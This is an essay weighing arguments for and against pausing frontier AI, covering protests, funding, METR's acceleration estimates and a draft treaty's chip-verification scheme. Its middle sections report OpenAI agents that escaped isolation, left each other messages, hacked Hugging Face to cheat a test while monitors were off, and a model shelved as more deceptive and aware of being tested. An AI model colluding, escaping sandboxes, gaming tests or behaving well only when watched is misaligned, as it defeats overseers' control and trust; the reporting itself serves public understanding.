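Five days later, Trump announced an "AI Force" and promised not to "hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry" (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). He said the existing justice system would deal with bad actors. In October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, "AI czar" to lead what Trump now called the Super Intelligence Force, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

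Clayton explicitly opposes a pause in the United States. He did not think any of the AI executives at a recent White House meeting considered it a good strategy, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (*特朗普“AI沙皇”人选曝光*, 2026). After the meeting, Trump said he and the executives had signed a morally binding agreement under which the companies would police themselves.

Stop the AI Race first asked for a joint pause, not one in the United States alone, so Clayton's remark doesn't show what he thinks of the group's original demand. Trump's vow in November to oppose "globalist" regulation suggests that the administration would reject a joint pause too.

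The Super Intelligence Force's actions have been a little more cautious than Trump's posts. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It also arranged for an incident-reporting system. Officials would have little reason to study whether people can control the models if they were sure the danger was a hoax.

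### Lives, medicine and money

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a moral case for developing AI quickly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder." Hyams (2026), a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, quoted these lines to attack them in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*. Hyams thinks accelerationists now prefer to talk about China because "delay is murder" loses votes.

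Calling a pause "murder" is an exaggeration, but the argument is serious. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and if better AI would bring cures sooner, some of the people who die during a pause would have lived. The protesters point out that narrow medical AI and existing models would still be available, but this would only reduce the harm of a pause, not eliminate it.

The longer a pause lasts, the more it must reduce the risk of extinction to save lives overall. As a rough calculation, suppose frontier AI would soon prevent one death in ten, or 6 million a year, and that a pause delays this by exactly as long as it lasts. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-year pause would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. A 30-year pause would have to cut it by more than 2.25 points. Counting future generations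 would make both thresholds much lower.

Andreessen's argument is therefore weak against a short pause that makes AI even slightly safer, but stronger against the open-ended pause that PauseAI wants. If a pause did nothing for safety, no benefit would offset the deaths it caused, so the two sides mostly disagree about whether the labs and researchers would use the time to make AI safer.

A pause could also destroy a lot of wealth. Stocks slipped on the morning of September 14 on the prospect of a slower AI buildout, which could reduce demand for chips and construction materials. A commenter in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) had heard from Anthropic employees that a slowdown might bring down the whole economy, but did not know whether to believe it. If the employees are right, a sudden halt would be dangerous, but a later one would probably be even more painful because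 more of the economy would depend on AI by then.

### Better models for defense and for safety research

Another common argument is that a pause would leave people less able to defend themselves. Improve the News, a site that prints opposing views of a news story side by side, includes an unsigned argument that "defenses against misuse need hands-on experience." For example, a hospital's security team will obey a pause, but the people trying to break into its computers may not. If they got better models and the security team did not, the pause would have helped the attackers.

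The protesters can reply that a pause would leave existing models in use, so defenders would keep the tools they have. Most attackers could not build anything better by themselves. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, pointed out that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence and that doing so takes tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines. A criminal gang has neither the experts nor the machines, but a hostile government might have both, so the argument against a pause is much stronger if governments could cheat without anyone noticing.

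The argument for building better models as a defense also assumes that the attackers are people. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. If a model might attack its own users, building a better one to defend them could make the problem worse.

Safety researchers cannot study a failure that appears only in models nobody has built, and a method that keeps today's models under control may stop working on stronger ones. The piece on Improve the News also calls it "backwards thinking" to regulate what does not exist yet.

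But researchers already have plenty to study. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI under control, investigated the July breach in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Redwood could probably use a year or two to work out why such breaches happen and test remedies on the same models. After 20 years, researchers might well have learned most of what they could from those models. So the need for frontier models is a reason to end a pause eventually, or to build stronger models in steps with time to study each one, but it is a weak reason to go at full speed.

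### Whether extinction takes too many assumptions

The Improve the News piece also says the doomsday case "rests on stacked premises" that real AI systems have already disproven. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the risks overblown. When Trump phoned Huang during a podcast interview on September 14, the two agreed there was too much alarm about AI. A pause would make Nvidia's chips less valuable, which is a reason to be wary of Huang's opinion but does not make it wrong.

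The objection can be put in numbers. Suppose four things have to happen for AI to kill everyone:

- AI becomes far more capable than people.
- It pursues goals that clash with theirs.
- Nobody stops it in time.
- It then does something that nobody survives.

If each of the four steps has a 60% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all four happening is about 13%. Someone could therefore think each step is more likely than not and still expect humanity to survive.

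Reasonable people disagree so much partly because this calculation multiplies four estimates together. If someone puts each step at 30% instead, the result falls below 1%. Halving all four estimates makes the result 16 times smaller.

Protesters could answer that 13% is still far too high and that the calculation leaves out deliberate misuse. The optimistic scenario also assumes that labs will make their models safe, keep criminals from stealing them and persuade governments to use them responsibly. The objection works well against anyone who is nearly certain of extinction, but less well against someone who wants a pause as a precaution.

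"Disproven" also seems too strong. The Associated Press story on ABC News described recent hacks as showing that AI agents can conspire to deceive humans, which at least somewhat supports the third step.

### Who would police a pause

To enforce a pause, a government or an international agency would need a great deal of power, because it would have to inspect data centers and decide which models were legal. A pause could also protect the leading companies from new competitors, especially if those companies helped write the rules.

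Officials with a general power to halt AI development could use it against a company they dislike and spare one they like. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic makes this worry more concrete. Trump boasted that his administration had stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The Pentagon has tried to label Anthropic a security risk, and the government temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. Chen's post raises the possibility of the government shutting Anthropic down in favor of the "X bot," presumably Elon Musk's Grok.

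The protesters reply that the race concentrates power too. If one company or country builds a superintelligence first and manages to control it, it may have more power than any regulator has ever had. This is a good reply if superintelligence is near, but if it is far off, competition between several labs is probably a better safeguard than one powerful agency.

The objection is strongest against the approval powers in Sanders and Casar's bill. It applies less to the conditional pledge, which would need auditors but would not give any official the power to ban a model.

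### Critics who call extinction talk a distraction

Some people who object to talk of extinction want more regulation. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares AI with drones. Governments regulated drones through a "lengthy, boring, and bureaucratic process," in which aviation experts studied realistic dangers, such as a drone hitting a passenger jet. Greenwood asks readers to imagine that almost all the money had gone instead to recent graduates and eccentric bloggers who worried about superintelligent dogs growing thumbs and flying drones into people.

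The joke contains two complaints. One is that extinction is a far-fetched worry, and the other is that worrying about it takes money and attention away from experts working on ordinary harms. The second could be true even if the first is not.

The evidence from 2026 mostly contradicts Greenwood on attention. In October, while extinction was in the news, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Ordinary harms evidently still got plenty of public attention, though they might have gotten more without the talk of extinction.

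Greenwood's argument about money is stronger. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy, granted Redwood Research $36 million, and even a small part of that would probably be a welcome sum for a group studying how chatbots affect schoolchildren. But it is hard to know whether the same donors would have funded such a study.

The comparison with aviation also partly supports the protesters' case. Regulators require evidence that a new type of airliner is safe before it carries passengers, which is closer to what PauseAI wants for AI than to how the labs release models now.

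Other critics, including Hyams, worry about extinction but don't put it ahead of other harms. He has "equally urgent concerns" about jobs, children, disinformation and inequality, and wrote that risks can be catastrophic without "killer robots."

### The charge of manufactured panic

Leslie Eastman called the September protest a "manufactured AI panic" on Legal Insurrection on September 21, and Welborn shared the claim on HotAir five days later. Eastman compared the protesters' warnings to earlier "mass hysteria events" that she blamed on leftists and the media. Trump similarly sees AI fears as one more hoax after climate change.

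The passage on HotAir gives no evidence of an organized campaign beyond the T-shirts and prepared message, and it names no funder. It also puts the march on a Friday, although Torrez and the New York Post article Eastman quoted both put it on Thursday. Eastman's original article covered protests in Poland and at OpenAI's Bellevue office as well. The Bellevue protest was part of a separate campaign, so the events are not evidence that one organization directed them all.

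The fear is also much more common than the protests. Wiblin cites polling in which large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia thought AI was advancing dangerously fast. A march of about two dozen people did not cause that concern. Wiblin adds that most of these people do not yet consider the issue extremely important, which may be why so few of them march. Activists are trying to make them care more, as all political campaigns do.

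### Who pays for the protests

Nobody appears to have published financial accounts for Stop the AI Race or named its donors. Trazzi raised money for his videos before the group existed. The group could have a wealthy backer, or its organizers could be paying for banners themselves.

More is known about its allies, and most of the sums are small:

- PauseAI US (2024) had received several small grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a funder of AI safety work, but nothing in the fund's main round. It had enough money only until the end of that year. Donations listed on an old fundraising page for PauseAI US include sums of $50, $400 and $1,000.
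- PauseAI begins its published funding scenarios at €200,000.
- Krueger, in *Evitable*, an appeal for the new organization, wanted $1.5 million. With 31 days left, it had raised $5,182. Evitable may have found other donors since.

Irreplaceable, which organized the October walkout, fits the charge better. Wise (2026) reported in *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* that the group was offering $2,000 a week for work on an "ostensibly grassroots" media campaign. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety. Wise links both organizations to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers and has long funded AI safety. Stop the AI Race was a partner in the walkout, but there is no published evidence that Irreplaceable paid it.

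A protest with paid organizers can still be genuine. Unions and climate groups employ them too, and few people doubt that their members have real complaints. But it would be misleading to call the walkout entirely spontaneous.

AI safety research has much richer donors than the protests do, and many of them got rich from AI. Chen thinks safety funding depends heavily on lab employees, the OpenAI Foundation and wealthy donors with a lot of money in AI. A real pause could wipe out much of these donors' wealth, which undermines the idea of a plot to destroy the industry. It could also help explain why they give more to research than to marches.

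### Political spending on both sides

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker that Stan cited. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. All outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), so AI super PACs accounted for about 2% of the total.

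The two main networks are Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and wants light regulation, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Several newer groups also support regulation. Curi (2026) gave figures for one of the largest, Guardrails Alliance, in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Hyams sits on Guardrails Alliance's board.

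| Group | What it wants | Known donors | Sums reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | light rules, with one national law overriding state laws | Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna; investor Ron Conway | $28.4 million spent by mid-October (Hashim and Irwin) |
| Public First | stronger safeguards | Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic, through the nonprofit | about $15 million spent on one primary (Stan) |
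| Guardrails Alliance | AI regulation | tech workers | $11.7 million raised, including its nonprofit arm (Curi) |
| Tomorrow Together | AI safety | not reported | $4 million in spending announced (Hashim and Irwin) |

By mid-October, the safety side had probably spent more. Curi put spending by AI safety groups and individual donors at $48 million, compared with $28.4 million for Leading the Future. The comparison is rough because Curi's figure includes individual donations, while the Leading the Future figure covers only one network.

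The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's main AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge gave a lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

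Leading the Future did not do much better in the autumn. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Brockman had already withdrawn a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt by OpenAI staff. But most of the Republicans backed by either side's super PACs in the closest races also lost, so the losses may be due more to a bad year for Republicans than to AI.

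None of this election money has a documented link to Stop the AI Race. The safety committees mostly want regulation rather than a pause. Anthropic is one of their main backers, and the protesters have marched to its offices at least three times.

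## How near AI is to escaping human control

Whether a pause would do more good than harm depends first on how soon AI could become dangerous. The protesters warn that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that progress will then become too fast for people to control, and that the result could kill vast numbers of people. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two. The evidence from 2026 supports the first claim much better than the third.

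### Whether AI will soon do most AI research

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a small METR team examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

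METR concluded that Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. It estimated that this number had grown 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends a lot on how the data are analyzed. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analyzing them gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

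A lab can also speed up without AI's help, by buying more chips or finding better methods. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the estimate of 1.9. METR thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is believable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment of evidence that METR itself thought had several plausible readings. For example, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted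 the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The finding also covers only "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and a clear way to check the work. Researchers must also decide what is worth trying, and Anthropic has said it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could give a model that ability, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. But most progress between big breakthroughs comes from incremental work, which Claude already does well.

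Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in a July post, listed in METR's *Notes*, that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implied that coding agents had more than doubled what individual researchers could do.

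AI did much worse in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR calculated that someone could spend only a few thousand dollars on AI agents before it made more sense to pay people, while an estimated $250,000 of human effort had gone into the contest, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Some of the models tried to cheat. METR had not tested the newest models, so this result may already be out of date.

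Some of the acceleration may also have started before AI could do much research. Epoch AI's April 2026 study *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time labs introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, which is not how labs have been training them to work.

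### OpenAI's pretraining data

On November 22, OpenAI published another kind of evidence, its figures for pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Pachocki released the figures because he wanted labs to have a common measure of progress for future safety standards.

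According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the later model.

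Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

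AI may not have caused this striking change. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so the gains from two years of ordinary human research arrived at once. If so, the fast decline should end when OpenAI has caught up. gw did not claim to know that this was right, but considered it the default explanation until someone offered a better one.

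A general measure of capability has not shown the same break, either. As a possible explanation, METR suggested on December 5 that models differ in how well they turn longer answers into better results, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). When he published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) noted that loss also leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. OpenAI's data therefore support the claim that progress has sped up somewhere, but METR's work at Anthropic is stronger evidence that AI is responsible.

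### Anthropic's own warning line

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, and the rough test is whether the pace doubles. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version called a speed-up of more than double "plausible," and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of its indicators.

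METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed.

Anthropic stated in its share-sale filing on November 10, five days after METR published its findings, that it had met the threshold. The policy lets the company count either observed or expected acceleration, and Anthropic was forecasting a dramatic acceleration rather than reporting one. The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters for safety, however.

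Recent forecasts of when AI research will be automated differ by several years. In February, Kwa's model predicted that 99% of it would be automated in about 2032. In November, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Claude could be leading research there by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Extrapolating that far is risky, but cautious forecasts haven't done well lately. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

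AI could well be doing most of the work at a leading lab within two or three years. It is much less certain that AI will also be choosing the research directions by then.

### When a speed-up becomes a runaway

Research that goes twice as fast is not necessarily out of control, because that depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months to build, and each generation makes research 50% faster. If each also takes 30% more work than the last, the next one arrives in 5.2 months and the one after that in 4.5, and progress keeps accelerating until something else stops it. If each takes twice as much work as the last, the wait grows to eight months and then almost eleven, so progress slows down again even though AI is doing more of the research.

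METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, which is some evidence for the first case. But it had only about a year of faster progress to judge from. Ideas could still become harder to find, or the number of chips could start to limit experiments.

People also need time to check what they have built. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, pointed out that METR was still studying how fast Amodei's company was moving when he called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI had already run into trouble that summer when its safety measures lagged behind.

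### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models it did not plan to release. The agents were supposed to work separately, many of them without internet access. They found flaws in a shared internal service, left each other messages on it, and used it to reach the internet.

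In early July, the agents' activity caused the service to break down. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it and closed some of the gaps. The rebuild also erased the message board, though the people in charge did not yet understand what the board was for. The agents had made another message board by July 8.

The agents were then taking a very difficult hacking test with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. Some agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They found leaked login details, broke into Hugging Face's servers, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, about a week after the break-in at Hugging Face began.

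Most of the agents already had the answers. They kept hacking because they had read that the test also checked how a model found an answer, though OpenAI's version did not use that check. One agent hesitated because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO." Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

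Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident is good evidence that AI agents can get past technical barriers and cooperate in ways their developer did not intend. It also shows a failure by people, because one of OpenAI's teams had noticed some of this behavior in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

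The break-in is much weaker evidence that people are about to lose control of AI for good. The agents were cheating on a test, and OpenAI could stop them once it found out. OpenAI had also left out many of its usual safeguards. Its monitors, which read the reasoning agents write as they work, were not running on this test. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. With the instructions and controls that ChatGPT customers get, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure was more than 100 times lower.

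A skeptic could fairly call this carelessness, which a company can fix. But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a lab runs huge numbers of agents. If safeguards cut the rate of attacks from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, a million runs would still produce 100 attacks. It is also worrying that a leading lab gave a hacking test to its most capable unreleased models with the monitors off. Competition gives labs a reason to skip such precautions.

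OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot." It paused some training, and at the end of August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they must now pause the activity. This rule should help as long as people can understand what the agents are doing in that time, which will be harder if AI is doing most of the research, including much of the monitoring.

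### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

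Both sides can cite this decision. OpenAI tested the model, disliked the results, and gave up a release at a time of intense competition, which is how safety testing ought to work. But a newer model from a leading lab had worse problems in important respects, about a month after the company had promised to work harder on them. Shelving a release also does not remove the risk inside the company, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

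OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It presumably did better on the tests, but a pass is less informative than a failure. In another of METR's notes, from November 16, Uzay Girit and colleagues compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of ability and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Models often noticed that a situation looked fake or that a task was a trap. A lab that finds deception has probably found a real problem, but a model that can tell when its honesty is being tested could behave well only during the test.

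The second claim therefore has some support, but less than the first. Labs have lost control of agents for days and have struggled to train newer models to behave as intended, but they have regained control each time, as far as anyone has reported.

### From losing control to killing people

No AI system has killed people on a vast scale, so the third claim rests on argument. The usual argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to gain power and to stop people from switching it off, even if it were not hostile to them.

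The Hugging Face incident fits part of this argument, because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and login details that might help the group. But killing billions of people would take more than access to servers. An AI would need a physical means, such as an engineered disease or control of systems that people cannot live without, and it would have to defeat everyone who tried to stop it. It is unclear whether greater intelligence would be enough, and nobody can test this safely.

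Deliberate misuse requires fewer assumptions than AI escaping human control, because the AI only has to do what its user wants. A terrorist group with a model that could design a virus might kill millions. Killing everyone would be much harder, and most people who want to do harm do not want that.

Expert surveys can show how convincing specialists find these arguments, but not whether the arguments are right. Katja Grace and colleagues ran one of the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in 2023. They received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5%. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

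When the researchers asked another group about the same outcome, but specified that it resulted from people's inability to control AI, the median estimate rose to 10%. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so many respondents probably did not have a firm number in mind. The question also included futures in which people survive without power, so the estimates for mass death alone should be somewhat lower.

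Experienced forecasters tend to be less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters," who had a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, gave 0.38%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Both groups also expected AI to reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad years later than it did, which is a reason to doubt their sense of the pace of AI but weaker evidence that they are wrong about extinction.

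The survey and the tournament both took place before 2026. They show that concern about extinction is common among researchers, and that very few people who study the question are close to certain either way.

### What would change each side's mind

Neither the protesters nor their main opponents seem to have said in advance what would prove them wrong, but some tests follow from their arguments.

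The first claim is the easiest to test. If AI were doing most of a lab's research and progress stayed at about twice its old pace for a couple of years, the protesters would have much less reason to worry about runaway progress. If the speed-up across all labs rose from a factor of 1.4 to well over 2, skeptics could no longer easily attribute it to how Anthropic scores its models. Either result would be more convincing if the labs let outsiders publish the data.

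The protesters should worry less about losing control of AI if much more capable agents worked for years under monitors that caught every serious attempt to leave a test environment, and if independent investigators confirmed that record. A method that reliably revealed a model's goals, even when researchers had trained the model to hide them, would be even more reassuring. Skeptics should take the danger more seriously if another breach happened with all of a lab's safeguards running, or if staff discovered a breach and could not stop it.

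The third claim is the hardest to settle. A few years without a disaster would not refute a warning about systems that do not exist yet, and conclusive evidence that AI causes extinction would come too late to act on. If an AI killed a number of people without being told to, that would persuade many skeptics, though some would still expect people to contain the next one.

Evidence has already changed some minds about the first claim. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

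## Whether a pause could be checked, and whether China would join

If a pause depends on everyone else stopping, each side needs a way to check whether the others have stopped. American labs might be satisfied with auditors, but the United States and China would want much stronger checks, because each would expect the other to hide something.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with this problem in mind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president, Nate Soares, was part of the coalition behind the March protest. It is unclear whether Stop the AI Race endorses this draft, but the draft is close to what the marchers called for on November 14.

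The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that acts only when both agree. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. Other countries would join over time. The halt could last for decades, and one suggested condition for ending it is a years-long record of alignment researchers solving the problems they set out to solve. The draft acknowledges that the political will for this does not exist yet.

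### Finding the chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive, use a lot of power and are hard to make, so the draft starts with the hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a data center that its government had declared to the technical body. Owners could keep their chips and keep using them for permitted work.

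Governments would have to list these chips within 120 days, update the list at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. To find chips missing from the lists, investigators would go through sales records, study satellite images, interview technicians and protect whistleblowers. They might also visit aluminum smelters, which use enough electricity to hide a data center's consumption.

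The table shows why size matters. The draft bans training that uses more than 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), which is the limit in the second column.

| H100s in one cluster | Time to reach the training limit | When the plan expects to find it | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 | easy |
| 10,000 | just over a day | day 1 | probably fairly easy |
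| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | day 100 | quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 | challenging |

The schedule in the third column comes from an appendix and doesn't quite match the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to register even the smallest of these clusters. The appendix's schedule is probably more realistic.

Clusters of around 1,000 chips are the main worry. A hundred thousand H100s need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and satellites can detect their substations and waste heat. A thousand need 0.7 megawatts, which would hardly stand out. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Somebody who hid 1% of the lower figure would have 1,000 chips and could pass the limit in 12 days.

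But a training run can exceed the limit without producing anything dangerous. The same 1,000 chips would need more than three years for a run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit. The draft sets its limit low partly to give inspectors time to find a hidden cluster before it does much harm.

New chips should be easier to track, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips for AI, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data center. Any factory where they couldn't do this would have to stop making AI chips. But China is building its own supply chain, so production may not stay this concentrated.

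### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. Companies could still run finished models for their customers, but they could not train large new ones.

Inspectors would work inside the data centers, using tamper-proof cameras and measuring power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what each chip was doing, and the technical body could rerun some of that work to check whether the results matched. Inspectors could also limit training cheaply by connecting the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only run one, so the data center could still serve customers but could not do much training.

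Chips that report on themselves would need fewer inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect reliable versions to take another two to five years. Until then, chips that nobody could check would have to be switched off. Sensitive military and intelligence sites would get lighter inspections, which seems hard to avoid but would give governments an obvious place to cheat.

The draft borrows much of this from arms control, where rivals who deeply distrust each other have accepted intrusive checks. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants, weigh large vehicles as they left and sometimes X-ray them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START I treaty in 1991. It took effect in 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and inspectors made hundreds of on-site visits in its first few years.

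However, chips are harder to check than missiles. Inspectors could count missiles, but a chip that runs a chatbot today can train a new model tomorrow, so someone would have to keep monitoring its use. The 1987 treaty also had no end date, but ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the old treaties show such measures are politically possible, but don't show that they would work for AI.

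### Limits on training, and surprise inspections

The draft divides training runs into three bands:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone could train a model without permission. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to do that much work.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body, use only approved methods, and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site.
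- Above 10^24, training would be illegal, with possible exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

For models that already exist, further training would have to stay below 10^23.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another like them. An American company that wanted to train even a mid-sized model would have to let a Chinese inspector check its methods. The draft lists leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks.

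Countries could also ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site. The host would have to open it within 24 hours, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

This part of the draft has a serious gap. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole council, which at first means the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection on its own soil. Each country would still have its own spies and satellites. A veto would look suspicious, but it would be much weaker evidence than what inspectors could see inside the building.

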